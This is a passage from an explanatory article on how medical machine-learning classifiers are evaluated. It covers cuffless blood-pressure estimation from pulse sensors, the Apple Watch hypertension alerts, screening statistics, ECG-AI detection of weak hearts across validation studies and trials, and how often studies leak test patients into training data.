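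Labelled data from the hospital may also represent life at home poorly, since people move around more there. The review *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* describes an Apple Watch detector that researchers tested unchanged in both settings. It detected all 19 convulsive seizures in hospital and all 10 at home, but false alarms rose from 0.05 per day in hospital to 0.13 at home, and the share of alarms that were real fell from 68% to 22%. Only three people had seizures at home, so the figures are uncertain. A patient-specific model trained during a hospital stay could have the same problem, and a test on later seizures from that stay would not reveal it.

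## Blood pressure from a pulse sensor: calibrating to the wearer

Smartwatches and hospital finger clips detect the pulse with light, a method called photoplethysmography (PPG). A small lamp shines into the skin, and a sensor measures how much of the light comes back or passes through. Blood absorbs light, so the signal changes as each heartbeat pushes more blood into the small vessels. Researchers train networks to estimate blood pressure from the shape of this pulse wave, which would spare people from being squeezed repeatedly by an inflatable cuff. The networks estimate systolic pressure, the peak during a heartbeat, and diastolic pressure, the lowest point between beats, both in millimetres of mercury (mmHg).

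The sensor measures changes in blood volume, not pressure. A stiff artery widens less than an elastic one for the same rise in pressure, and arteries stiffen with age and disease. The recorded wave also depends on the anatomy of the finger or wrist and on how hard the sensor presses on the skin. Two people with similar waves can therefore have quite different blood pressures.

### Three ways to use data from the wearer

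A person's blood pressure at a given moment can be written as

$$y_{pi} = \mu + b_p + w_{pi}$$

where μ is the population average, $b_p$ is how far person p's usual pressure lies from that average, and $w_{pi}$ is how far the pressure at moment i lies from the person's usual level. Models differ in how much they are told about $b_p$:

- A calibration-free model has no pressure readings from the wearer, so it must estimate both $b_p$ and $w_{pi}$ from the pulse wave.
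- A cuff-calibrated model starts from one or a few cuff readings, which show roughly what the wearer's usual pressure is. It then has to estimate how the pressure has changed since.
- A model trained on the wearer has seen many of that person's pulse waves, each with a measured pressure.

According to *Exploring the limitations of blood pressure estimation using the photoplethysmography signal* (2024), most PPG studies use calibration-free models, which generally estimate blood pressure poorly.

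The word "calibration" can be misleading in blood-pressure benchmarks, because it can mean training on far more data from each patient than someone supplies when calibrating a watch with a cuff. Earlier studies had prepared their data too differently to compare, so *PulseDB* (Wang, Mohseni and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset that many benchmarks use. It contains ten-second pulse segments from patients in surgery or intensive care, with pressures measured inside an artery. In its "calibration-based" test, the same patients appear in the training and test data. In the surgical half of the dataset, each of 1,293 patients contributes about 324 training segments, or 54 minutes of signal with measured pressures.

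### The same networks on known and new patients

Moulaeifard, Coquelin and colleagues (2025), in *Machine-learning for photoplethysmography analysis*, tested 17 models on the surgical data. The table shows the average size of the systolic error for four of them and for a baseline that predicts the median pressure of the training data for everyone.

| Model | Patients seen in training | New patients |
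|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 14.9 mmHg | 14.9 mmHg |
| iTransformer | 12.7 mmHg | 13.2 mmHg |
| LeNet1d, a small convolutional network | 11.8 mmHg | 12.4 mmHg |
| XResNet1d101, a deep convolutional network | 9.1 mmHg | 12.4 mmHg |
| PPNet, a hybrid network | 8.8 mmHg | 12.6 mmHg |

The small LeNet1d did as well as the deep network on new patients but almost three points worse on known patients, probably because it has less capacity to memorise how each patient's pulse relates to blood pressure.

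The two columns come from separately trained networks. Moulaeifard, Charlton and Strodthoff (2025), in *Generalizable deep learning for photoplethysmography-based blood pressure estimation*, also tested a single trained network on both kinds of patient. After training on 2,494 people, it had an average systolic error of 9.4 mmHg on other segments from those people and 15.5 mmHg on 279 new patients. Always guessing the same pressure gave an error of 16.5 mmHg on the new patients, only slightly worse than the network. Training and selecting a network for use on new patients reduced the error only to 14.0 mmHg.

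Results varied even more between datasets. A network trained on surgical patients had systolic errors of 10 mmHg on recordings of 40 mostly healthy people and 25 mmHg on a large intensive-care dataset. Errors tended to be larger on datasets whose pressures differed more from those in the training data.

Even the results on new patients may overstate how accurate a watch would be. PulseDB leaves out segments in which the pulse wave and the arterial pressure wave correlate below 0.9. A watch can't apply this filter, because it has no arterial pressure wave to compare with. A watch also measures the pulse at the wrist, but the review *Towards trustworthy AI-driven cuffless blood pressure monitoring* (2026) found that more studies placed PPG sensors on the finger than on the wrist.

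### Repeating the wearer's average

Suppose that people's usual systolic pressures have a standard deviation of 15 mmHg, and that each person's pressure varies around its usual level with a standard deviation of 6 mmHg. A model recognises each wearer and always returns that wearer's average. If both kinds of variation follow a bell curve, the average error is about 0.8 times the standard deviation:

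| Prediction | Standard deviation of the errors | Average size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Population average for everyone | √(15² + 6²) ≈ 16.2 mmHg | 12.9 mmHg |
| Each wearer's own average | 6 mmHg | 4.8 mmHg |

The model's R² of 15²/(15² + 6²) ≈ 0.86 looks excellent, but the model never detects a change in a wearer's pressure. If a new drug lowers a wearer's usual pressure from 150 to 130 mmHg, the model still returns 150, so the drug seems not to work.

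Researchers can test whether a model relies mainly on the wearer's average blood pressure by comparing it with a baseline that ignores the pulse signal and always predicts that average. Moulaeifard and colleagues compared 17 models with a baseline that predicted the median for each patient seen in training. Its systolic error was 10.7 mmHg, and nine of the models did worse. The best model's error was 8.0 mmHg. Without using the pulse signal, the baseline achieved about 60% of that model's improvement over guessing the same value for everyone.

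For diastolic pressure, predicting each patient's own median was off by 5.8 mmHg. Only one model clearly did better, with an error of 5.1 mmHg. The spread of the baseline errors implies that about 58% of the variance in diastolic pressure lay between patients, compared with 43% for systolic pressure. Knowing the patient therefore helped more with diastolic pressure, which partly explains why the other models did not clearly beat the median.

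The baseline is hardest to beat when each person's pressure is steady. *Benchmarking and Enhancing PPG-Based Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Methods* (2026) uses a dataset of adults with normal pressure and stable circulation. A small error in such a group could come mostly from information about the wearer's usual pressure.

### Testing after the pressure has changed

For a cuff-calibrated model, the equivalent baseline is to repeat the calibration reading. *Context-Augmented, Session-Calibrated Blood Pressure Tracking from Photoplethysmography* (Adewumi and Oladunni, 2026) used this baseline with 653 people whose pressure was measured at rest, during exercise and on a return visit. Each person supplied three initial cuff readings, and the models estimated 7,879 later readings, taken either within about 45 minutes or 21 to 33 hours afterwards. Training excluded all of the test people's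 later readings, so this was a subject-independent test of a calibrated model.

| Information used | Systolic error | Diastolic error |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three cuff readings, repeated | 9.79 mmHg | 6.77 mmHg |
| Cuff readings and elapsed time | 8.43 mmHg | 6.47 mmHg |
| Cuff readings, time, posture and activity | 7.92 mmHg | 6.26 mmHg |
| All of these and the pulse signal | 7.71 mmHg | 6.13 mmHg |

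The pulse signal accounts for only 0.21 of the 2.08 mmHg improvement in systolic error. Most of the rest came from the time since calibration, probably because people went through the study's activities in a similar order. That information would be much less useful in daily life. The posture and activity labels also came from the study protocol, whereas a watch would have to infer them from its sensors.

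The pulse signal was more useful when the model had neither the clock nor these labels, reducing the systolic error from 10.02 to 8.97 mmHg, perhaps because it shows when someone is exercising. So the signal contains information about changes in pressure, but much of it overlaps with simpler information about what the wearer is doing.

Calibration can also go out of date quickly. In a separate test on 227 surgical patients, Adewumi and Oladunni used a pressure taken early in each recording as the estimate for later pressures, and the average systolic error was 25.3 mmHg. A model that also used time, age, sex and history of hypertension reduced the error to 15.8 mmHg, and adding the pulse signal reduced it to 15.4 mmHg.

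Recalibrating more often helps but requires more cuff readings. *Change Point-Aware Evaluation and Re-Calibration of PPG-Based Blood Pressure Estimation* (Tae, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared three recalibration schedules on hospital recordings from PulseDB. PPG2BP-Net takes the calibration data as an extra input, while test-time calibration retrains the network on that data.

| Schedule | Calibrations per case | PPG2BP-Net, systolic error | Test-time calibration, systolic error |
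|---|---|---|---|
| Every two hours | 3.3 | 9.3 mmHg | 11.3 mmHg |
| Extra calibrations at random times | 9.9 | 7.4 mmHg | 9.3 mmHg |
| Extra calibrations when pressure shifted | 9.8 | 5.8 mmHg | 9.0 mmHg |

Tae and colleagues conclude that the timing of calibrations matters at least as much as their frequency. The results for PPG2BP-Net roughly support this, but with test-time calibration, nearly all of the improvement came from more readings. The result in the last row also depends on using the arterial pressure to find the shifts. When a detector found them from the pulse signal instead, test-time calibration had an error of 9.2 mmHg, compared with 9.5 mmHg for the same number of random extra calibrations.

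### Comparing a new wearer with a known one

The known and new patients in PulseDB are different people, so some of the gap between the two tests could come from who is in each group. *Take it Personally*, the study that detects intense emotions with a pulse sensor, avoids this problem by testing all its models on the same later days of the same 24 people. Its scores are F1 averaged over the two classes, "intense emotion" and "no intense emotion".

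| Training data | F1 |
|---|---|
| Other people only | 0.42–0.44 |
| Other people and the wearer's earlier days | 0.44–0.47 |
| The wearer's earlier days only | 0.53–0.54 |
| None (random guessing) | 0.49 |

Only the personal models did better than guessing, and only slightly. Adding other people's data seems to have obscured what was specific to the wearer. The balance between personal data and other people's data may differ for blood pressure, but the same study design would work well there if researchers added the wearer's last cuff reading as a fourth method to compare.

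### What regulators ask of cuffless devices

In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance, *Cuffless Non-invasive Blood Pressure Measuring Devices*, on how developers should test devices that they submit for clearance. It is not binding. For a device that starts from a cuff reading, it recommends three separate tests:

- A static test, shortly after calibration, checks whether the device is accurate at the start.
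- A stability test checks whether it stays accurate for as long as its label promises. For a promise of 28 days, FDA suggests testing around day 14 and again on day 28.
- A change test checks whether it follows pressure up and down. At least 30% of the measurements should be large increases and at least 30% large decreases. "Large" means at least 15 mmHg systolic or 10 mmHg diastolic from the calibration reading.

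In each test, the errors should average within ±5 mmHg, and their standard deviation should be below 8 mmHg. The FDA also sets a limit that depends on both figures. It recommends at least 85 participants aged 21 to 50, and typically 85 more for each special population, such as people over 50 or people with irregular heartbeats.

The model that always returns the wearer's average shows why the change test is needed. In ordinary use, its average error is zero and its errors have a standard deviation of 6 mmHg, so it meets the main criterion. In the change test, it would be wrong by about 15 mmHg or more every time. Its average error could still be zero if increases and decreases were equally common, but the standard deviation would be at least 15 mmHg, and the model would fail. FDA also asks for the change test from devices that calibrate with personal details such as age and weight, because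 a model can use these to estimate a wearer's likely pressure without detecting any change.

Adewumi and Oladunni's calibrated model had an average systolic error close to zero, but its errors had a standard deviation of 11 mmHg. This suggests that individual readings were not accurate enough, although the study was not a device test.

Some products may avoid this review under the policy on "general wellness" products that FDA revised in 2026. FDA had previously been stricter about a feature called Blood Pressure Insights. Hardian Health's *Blood pressure, wearables, and FDA General Wellness Guidance* quotes an FDA letter in which the agency treated estimating blood pressure as inherently linked to diagnosing high or low pressure. According to RAPS's *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices*, the revised policy may now cover optical sensors that measure blood pressure if their output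 is solely for wellness. A summary by the law firm AGG, *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, adds that the product must also pose a low risk to users. Buyers therefore shouldn't assume that a wellness reading has passed the change test.

### Notifications for people who have never calibrated

A calibrated device starts with the wearer's usual blood pressure, measured with a cuff, and has to track changes from it. A hypertension notification feature instead has to determine whether a new wearer's usual pressure is high, and it can ignore changes from hour to hour.

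*Hypertension Notification Feature on Apple Watch* (Apple, 2025) describes how the watch checks for signs of hypertension without a cuff reading. About every two hours, it records a minute of pulse signal while the wearer sits still. A deep network turns each recording into features, and a simpler model converts these into a risk score. The software averages the scores from waking hours over 30 days and notifies the wearer if the average is above a threshold, but it never displays a blood pressure.

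The FDA cleared the feature in September 2025 for adults aged 22 and over without a diagnosis of hypertension. According to the clearance summary (FDA, 2025), Apple split the development data by person, so no one's data appeared on both sides. A separate final study enrolled 2,229 people, of whom 1,863 supplied enough data. Participants measured their blood pressure at home with a cuff for 30 days, and an average of at least 130 mmHg systolic or 80 mmHg diastolic counted as hypertension.

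| Average home pressure | People | Received a notification |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 970 | 4.7% |
| Elevated, but below hypertension | 308 | 17.2% |
| Stage 1 hypertension | 304 | 29.6% |
| Stage 2 hypertension (at least 135 or 85) | 281 | 53.7% |

Overall, sensitivity was 41.2% and specificity was 92.3%. The feature missed most people with hypertension, including nearly half of those with the more severe stage. A report by PMDA, Japan's medical device regulator, gives the study's modest targets as 30% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Apple chose a threshold that limits false alarms, and it warns in its instructions that not getting a notification does not rule out hypertension. The notification encourages the wearer to take cuff readings at home for a week and then see a doctor, according to AAFP's *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension*.

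The feature isn't intended for monitoring treatment, and these figures can't show whether it could do so, because they compare people with different usual pressures, not the same person before and after a change.

A longer study followed 187 people without hypertension through six separate 30-day periods. After adjustment for demographic differences from the main study, specificity over all six periods was 86.4%. If false alarms occurred at random, with a 7.7% chance each month, only about 62% of people would have none in six months. The much higher observed figure suggests that false alarms tend to recur in the same people, perhaps because their pulse waves resemble those of people with hypertension. Missed cases may also recur in the same people, so the watch may not detect many of the people it missed in the first month, even if they wear it for longer.

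## Screening and diagnosis: what accuracy on unseen patients means

The watch's hypertension notification is a form of screening, which means testing people who have no known complaint. Usually only a few of them are ill. Diagnosis starts with a complaint, such as tremor, breathlessness or memory loss. The suspected disease is fairly common among people referred for such symptoms, but other illnesses can cause them too.

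Screening and diagnosis both involve new people, so both call for a subject-independent test. But a study can still test on the wrong people, even if no one's records appear in both the training and test sets. A screening classifier needs to be tested on ordinary people, most of them well and those who are ill often only mildly ill, while a diagnostic classifier needs to be tested on patients with the symptoms in question, including those who turn out to have something else.

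### The same accuracy at 1% and at 40%

Suppose 10,000 people take a screening test for a disease that 1% of them have. A classifier with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 99 of the 100 ill people and 99 of the 9,900 others. A classifier with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity flags 80 ill people and 1,980 others. The table repeats the calculation for 10,000 patients at a specialist clinic where 40% have the disease.

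| Prevalence | Sensitivity and specificity | True alarms | False alarms | Missed cases | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 99 | 99 | 1 | 50% |
| 1% | 80% | 80 | 1,980 | 20 | 3.9% |
| 40% | 99% | 3,960 | 60 | 40 | 98.5% |
| 40% | 80% | 3,200 | 1,200 | 800 | 73% |

In terms of odds, the calculation is a single multiplication:

$$\text{odds after a positive result} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1 - \text{specificity}}$$

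If sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 4 and a negative result divides them by 4. In screening, a positive result raises the odds from 1:99 to 4:99, so the person is still very probably well. In the clinic, a positive result raises the odds from 2:3 to 8:3. A negative result there still leaves a one-in-seven chance of disease, and few doctors would stop investigating at that point.

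Suppose the 99% comes from a subject-dependent test and the true figure for new people is 80%. A health service that trusts the 99% will plan for 198 follow-up examinations, two for each case found. It will need 2,060, or about 26 for each case found, and the test will miss 20 cases instead of one. That many follow-ups might be acceptable if each is a cuff reading, but probably not if each is a lumbar puncture.

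The gap was much larger in the Alzheimer's EEG experiment, where accuracy was 99.8% in the subject-dependent test and 53.0% on new people. If we use each accuracy as both the sensitivity and the specificity, the subject-dependent test would lead us to expect about 100 true alarms and 20 false ones among the 10,000 people screened. With the accuracy on new people, we would expect 53 true alarms and 4,653 false ones, so only 1.1% of the people flagged would have the disease, about the same as among people picked at random.

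Published positive predictive values can mislead even when the test subjects are new, because many datasets contain equal numbers of patients and controls. A classifier with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a positive predictive value of 80% in such a dataset, compared with 3.9% in the screening example.

### Clear cases and healthy volunteers

Many studies compare patients with an established diagnosis with healthy volunteers. This makes classification too easy, because the patients often have obvious disease and the volunteers have no illness that resembles it. A classifier that responds to any tremor could do well in such a study of Parkinson's disease. But in a clinic, many people without the disease were referred because they also have a tremor.

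Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 5% of healthy people and 40% of people with a similar illness. Of the 6,000 clinic patients without the disease, 5,000 have the similar illness and 1,000 are healthy. The classifier wrongly flags 2,050 of them, so its specificity is 66%. Based on the study with volunteers, we would have expected 300 false alarms and a specificity of 95%. The Alzheimer's EEG experiment had a more realistic comparison group than most, because its controls had also gone to the memory clinic with complaints.

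The severity of the disease matters too. One example is a network that detects a weak heart from the ECG. Doctors measure the heart's pumping strength by the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the left ventricle that each beat pumps out. They usually measure this with an ultrasound scan called an echocardiogram. Carter, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm*, tested software meant to flag everyone with an ejection fraction of 40% or lower. The two middle rows of the table follow from the totals in their paper.

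| Ejection fraction | People | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 30% or lower | 545 | 92% |
| Above 30%, up to 40% | 551 | about 77% |
| Above 40%, below 50% | 924 | about 51% |
| 50% or higher | 11,940 | 14% |

Across all participants, sensitivity was 84.5% and specificity was 83.6%. If the researchers had recruited only people with clearly weak or clearly normal hearts, sensitivity would have been 92.3% and specificity 86.3%. The software misclassified about half of the people just above the 40% cutoff.

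### The original test at the Mayo Clinic

Attia, Kapa and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic developed the first version of this network, described in *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram* (2019). They trained it to detect an ejection fraction of 35% or lower, using ECGs from 44,959 patients who had also had an echocardiogram, and tested it on 52,870 other patients. The AUROC was 0.93, with a sensitivity of 86.3% and a specificity of 85.7%. About 7.8% of the patients had a low ejection fraction, so roughly a third of the positive results would have been correct.

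This test showed that an ECG contains information about pumping strength that carries over to new patients, and the large number of patients makes the figures precise. But the patients all came from one hospital group, and a doctor already had a reason to order an echocardiogram for each of them.

The researchers also followed patients whose ECG was positive even though their heart pumped well enough. These patients were about four times as likely to develop a weak heart later as those with a negative ECG, so some of the false alarms may have been early warnings. König, Hohenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-based identification of left ventricular systolic dysfunction from 12-lead electrocardiograms*, found almost the same ratio with a different network in Leipzig. The absolute risk was still modest. Among the Leipzig patients with a normal first scan and a later scan,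 about 9% of those with high scores later developed a weak heart, compared with 4.2% overall.

### A general population and an emergency department

In *External validation of a deep learning electrocardiogram algorithm to detect ventricular dysfunction*, Attia, Tseng and colleagues (2021) ran the Mayo network unchanged on 4,277 adults aged 35 to 69 in two Russian cities. The participants were a random sample of residents, similar to the people a screening programme would test. Only 26 (0.6%) had an ejection fraction of 35% or lower.

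The AUROC was 0.82. At the original cut-off, an output of 0.256, the network flagged 118 people, seven of whom had a weak heart, so its positive predictive value was 5.9%. It missed 19 of the 26 people with a weak heart, a sensitivity of 26.9% (95% interval 11.6 to 47.8). Its accuracy was 97.0%, whereas declaring everyone healthy would have been 99.4% accurate.

The rarity of the condition helps to explain the low positive predictive value, but it can't explain the missed cases. If the Russian cases had been like those at the Mayo Clinic, only fewer, the network would still have found about 86% of them. Instead, sensitivity fell while specificity rose to 97.4%, which suggests that the network gave lower scores to people both with and without a weak heart. The Russian participants were younger than the Mayo patients and had fewer other illnesses, which could have lowered their scores.

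Measurement may also have contributed. Two ways of calculating the ejection fraction agreed poorly in the Russian data, so some of the 26 may not have had a weak heart. But the researchers found no significant effect of either the measurement method or the ECG's length on the results.

They also tried lower cut-offs. At 0.0163, the network found 22 of the 26 cases but flagged 1,543 people, more than a third of the sample. Each of the 15 additional cases would have required 95 more echocardiograms. These figures may be slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the cut-off using the same 26 cases.

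A later paper on a single-lead version of the network, *Point-of-care screening for heart failure with reduced ejection fraction using artificial intelligence* (Bachtiger, Petri and colleagues, 2022), gives the Russian results as 80.8% sensitivity and 67.3% specificity. Those figures come from one of the lower cut-offs. The summary does not mention that the original cut-off found about a quarter of the cases.

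*Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* (Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues, 2026) also describes a study of the network in a setting closer to diagnosis. The patients were 1,606 adults who came to a Mayo emergency department short of breath, a symptom with many causes besides a weak heart. Sensitivity was 74% and specificity 87%. About 40% of positive results and 97% of negative ones were correct. The AUROC was 0.89, compared with 0.80 for NT-proBNP, a blood test that doctors already use for suspected heart failure. A diagnostic study needs this comparison because a new test is useful only if it adds something to existing ones.

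### Calibration of probabilities

The network's output is a number between 0 and 1, which its developers describe as the probability of a weak heart. The outputs are well calibrated if, for example, about 20 in 100 people who receive a 0.2 have the condition. The AUROC doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the outputs, so dividing every output by ten wouldn't change the AUROC.

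Published cut-offs allow a rough check. If s is the output and π the prevalence, then

$$\frac{P(\text{ill} \mid s)}{P(\text{well} \mid s)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{p(s \mid \text{ill})}{p(s \mid \text{well})}$$

The sum of sensitivity and specificity is greatest when the cut-off is the output that ill and well people are equally likely to receive. Because that output is equally likely in both groups, the true chance of disease among people who receive it equals the prevalence. In a calibrated network, the cut-off that maximises the sum should therefore be close to the prevalence.

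In the Russian sample, that cut-off was 1.6% (interval 1.3 to 4.0) and the prevalence was 0.6%, which suggests that the Mayo network overstated the risk there. In Leipzig, the other network's cut-off was 4.7% (interval 4.0 to 6.4) and the prevalence was 14.9%, so that network probably understated the risk. A hospital can correct such errors without retraining the network by comparing the network's outputs with echocardiograms from local patients. Bollmann and colleagues recommend checking cut-offs against the local population and recalibrating where necessary.

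Doctors who use the commercial version can't see the probability. According to Carter and colleagues, US rules currently restrict such software to reporting a category, such as positive or negative. The doctor has to judge how likely a positive result is to be correct for a particular patient, and that likelihood can range from about 6%, as in the Russian sample, to about 40%, as in the emergency department.

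### EAGLE: a trial of the network in primary care

Accuracy tests can't show whether doctors act on a result, or whether they would have found the same patients without it. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021) reports EAGLE, a randomised trial that addressed both questions. The researchers randomly assigned 120 primary care teams either to have access to the network's results (181 clinicians) or to provide usual care (177 clinicians). Randomising whole teams made it less likely that clinicians would apply what they had learned from the network to patients in the comparison group.

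The trial covered 22,641 adults without known heart failure who had an ECG as part of routine care. Many of them presumably had the ECG for a medical reason, so this was not quite screening. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* reports that a positive result triggered an email to the clinician suggesting an echocardiogram. Clinicians received reminders if they neither ordered one nor explained why they hadn't.

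| | Usual care | With access to results |
|---|---|---|
| New diagnosis of low ejection fraction within 90 days, all patients | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| The same, patients with a positive ECG result | 14.5% | 19.5% |
| Echocardiogram, all patients | 18.2% | 19.2% |
| Echocardiogram, patients with a positive ECG result | 38.1% | 49.6% |

Here "low" meant 50% or lower, a wider definition than the one used to train the network. Access to the results led to roughly one more diagnosis per 200 patients. The odds ratio was 1.32 (interval 1.01 to 1.61), so the true effect could be very small.

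The network also analysed the ECGs of patients in the usual-care group, but their clinicians did not see the results. Of the patients it flagged in that group, 14.5% still received a diagnosis. About three-quarters of the diagnoses among flagged patients in the other group would therefore probably have been made anyway, which no accuracy test could have shown.

*Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* reports that the share of patients diagnosed with an ejection fraction of 40% or lower rose from 0.6% to 0.9%. In both groups, about 22% of flagged patients who had an echocardiogram had an ejection fraction that low. The extra scans thus found low ejection fractions about as often as the scans clinicians ordered without the network's help.

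The trial couldn't measure sensitivity or specificity because about four in five patients had no echocardiogram, including half of those flagged in the group with access to results. It also took place in the Mayo Clinic's practices. The clinic paid for it and has licensed the network to a company, Anumana, according to Mayo Clinic's *Trial demonstrates early AI-guided detection of heart disease in routine practice*.

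### The commercial version at four other health systems

Anumana retrained the network to detect an ejection fraction of 40% or lower and turned it into a medical device. In a 2026 study funded by Anumana, Carter and colleagues tested this version at four US health systems outside the Mayo Clinic. They had fixed the cut-off beforehand and required the lower bounds of the 95% intervals for both sensitivity and specificity to exceed 80%. Both met this requirement, and the FDA cleared the device based on these results.

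The table compares the accuracy tests. The positive predictive value for the 2019 patients and the prevalence in the emergency department are estimates based on the other figures in the same row.

| People tested | Low means | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo patients, 2019 | 35% or lower | 7.8% | 86.3% | 85.7% | about 34% |
| Russian adults, original cut-off | 35% or lower | 0.6% | 26.9% | 97.4% | 5.9% |
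| Breathless emergency patients | 35% or lower | about 10% | 74% | 87% | about 40% |
| Four US health systems, commercial version | 40% or lower | 7.9% | 84.5% | 83.6% | 30.5% |

The new test showed that the device works at other hospitals, but 2,040 of the 16,000 ECGs failed the quality checks, mostly because of the filter settings on the machines that recorded them. If each failed ECG counts as a wrong answer, sensitivity falls to 76.5% and specificity to 72.7%. This way of counting is harsh, but a clinic whose machine used those filter settings would get no answer for the affected patients.

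Carter and colleagues suggest that doctors could put off an echocardiogram after a negative result, because 98.4% of negative results were right. However, 92.1% of the patients did not have a low ejection fraction, and the device missed about 170 of the 1,096 who did. The patients also differed from a screening population, since all of them had had an echocardiogram within 30 days of the ECG and 24% already had a diagnosis of heart failure.

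Other recent validations have the same limitation. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases*, a 2026 meta-analysis, pools five external tests of networks for low ejection fraction and finds a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 79%. Prevalence in these tests ranged from 6.0% to 15.6%, at least ten times that in the Russian sample. Independent researchers often can't run such tests because they can't obtain the networks. Bollmann and colleagues cite a study whose researchers identified 51 published networks for this task and could obtain only four.

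### Trials from 2025 and 2026

*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a different network in 13,631 hospital patients in Taiwan who were not on cardiology wards. New diagnoses of low ejection fraction rose by about half. The total number of echocardiograms hardly changed, but doctors consulted cardiologists more often about flagged patients, and those patients' scans were more likely to find low ejection fraction (34.2% compared with 20.2%).

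*Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* combines this trial with EAGLE and a smaller one among pregnant women and new mothers in Nigeria. Patients whose clinicians received the results were 1.36 times as likely to get a new diagnosis (95% interval 1.12 to 1.64). The meta-analysis counts EAGLE's 22,641 patients as only 12,216 because patients of the same care team resemble each other, as records of the same person do. Each team had almost 190 patients, so by the formula given earlier for records, a correlation of about 0.005 within teams would be enough to cause this reduction.

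A British trial had a less encouraging result. The Mayo Clinic had also licensed its network for handheld devices, and Bachtiger and colleagues had tested the single-lead version in a stethoscope that records an ECG. Among 1,050 Londoners attending for an echocardiogram, its AUROC was 0.85. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) then randomised 205 general practices to AI stethoscopes or usual care. The stethoscopes ran three algorithms, one of them to detect an ejection fraction of 40% or lower. After a year, the rate of new heart failure diagnoses in the practices given the stethoscopes was 0.94 times that in the others (interval 0.86 to 1.02), so there was no sign of a benefit.

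The main reason was probably lack of use. The practices with stethoscopes had 701,933 registered patients but recorded only 12,725 examinations, so the device reached less than 2% of them. If it had doubled the detection of heart failure among the patients examined, and their risk had been average, the rate for the whole group would have risen by less than 2%. A trial of this size can't detect such a small change. Medcalf writes in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* that use declined in some practices because the device added steps and did not fit well with the electronic records.

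Patients examined with the device were 2.33 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure as similar patients in the other practices. StatsChat (2026) points out that this comparison is no longer randomised and depends on how well the researchers matched the two groups. Doctors may have used the device mainly on patients they already suspected of having heart disease, who would have received more diagnoses anyway.

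A randomised trial of the commercial ECG software at several US sites could have shown whether EAGLE's result holds in other health systems. ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists the trial, *A Multicenter Pragmatic Implementation Study of ECG-AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Software*, as terminated, with 11,610 patients enrolled. Mayo Clinic's page on it lists no publications.

More diagnoses don't necessarily mean better health. Bollmann and colleagues found no evidence so far that these networks reduce hospital admissions for heart failure or deaths, and neither EAGLE nor the Taiwanese trial was designed to show such an effect. The cost-effectiveness study based on EAGLE estimates the long-term benefit by combining the trial's diagnosis rates with the results of drug trials. It assumes that people whose weak heart was found by an algorithm benefit from treatment as much as the patients in those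 drug trials, who may have been more seriously ill.

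## Why many studies test on patients seen in training

The ECG networks in the previous section were tested on new patients, but many published classifiers never are. Several groups have counted how often researchers test on new people, most recently Racz and Csukly (2026) in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*. The table compares their survey with four earlier ones.

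| Survey | Papers | Share that tested on new people | Treatment of papers with an unclear split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeb and colleagues | 62 on wearables and smartphones | 55% | left out |
| Xiao and colleagues | 368 on the ECG | 10% | counted separately |
| Brookshire and colleagues | 63 on the EEG | 27% | mostly counted as testing on known people |
| Silva and colleagues | 122 on the ECG | 30% | no separate category |
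| Racz and Csukly | 95 on the EEG in schizophrenia | 43% | counted separately |

### How the surveys chose and counted papers

Xiao and colleagues came closest to a full count by searching four databases for deep-learning studies of arrhythmia up to the end of 2022. Of the 368 studies they included, 319 tested only on patients seen in training, 27 only on new patients, and 11 on both.

The other surveys are more selective. Saeb and colleagues searched Google Scholar for papers since 2010 with words such as "wearable" or "smartphone" in the title, and screened the first 200 of 369 results. They found 28 papers that split by record and 34 that split by subject. Brookshire and colleagues searched for deep-learning EEG studies of six conditions, checked the reference lists for more, and say their search was not exhaustive. Silva and colleagues chose 100 of their 122 papers because they were highly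 cited and the other 22 because they dealt with low-power devices. We therefore can't treat the difference between 10% and 30% in the two ECG surveys as evidence of progress.

How unclear papers are counted can change the result a lot. Racz and Csukly found 41 papers that put the same people in the training and test data, 41 that did not, and 13 whose descriptions were too vague to tell. The share of faulty papers is 43% if the vague ones count as sound, 50% if they are left out, and 57% if they count as faulty.

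Brookshire and colleagues classed a paper as segment-based if it described cutting recordings into segments but didn't mention keeping each subject's segments together. Their firmest finding is therefore that 17 of 63 papers clearly avoided leakage. The other 46 may not all have had it, although Racz and Csukly cite the survey as finding leakage in over 70% of studies.

Papers that test on patients seen in training report better results. Saeb and colleagues could extract an accuracy from 47 of the 62 papers they reviewed, and the median error was 5.6% with record-wise splits and 13.0% with subject-wise splits. These papers studied different problems, so the split may not account for the whole gap. Racz and Csukly provide a closer comparison from six papers that ran both tests on the same data. Average accuracy was 99.0% when segments were split at random and 88.1% when the models were tested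 on new people.

### Whether practice is improving

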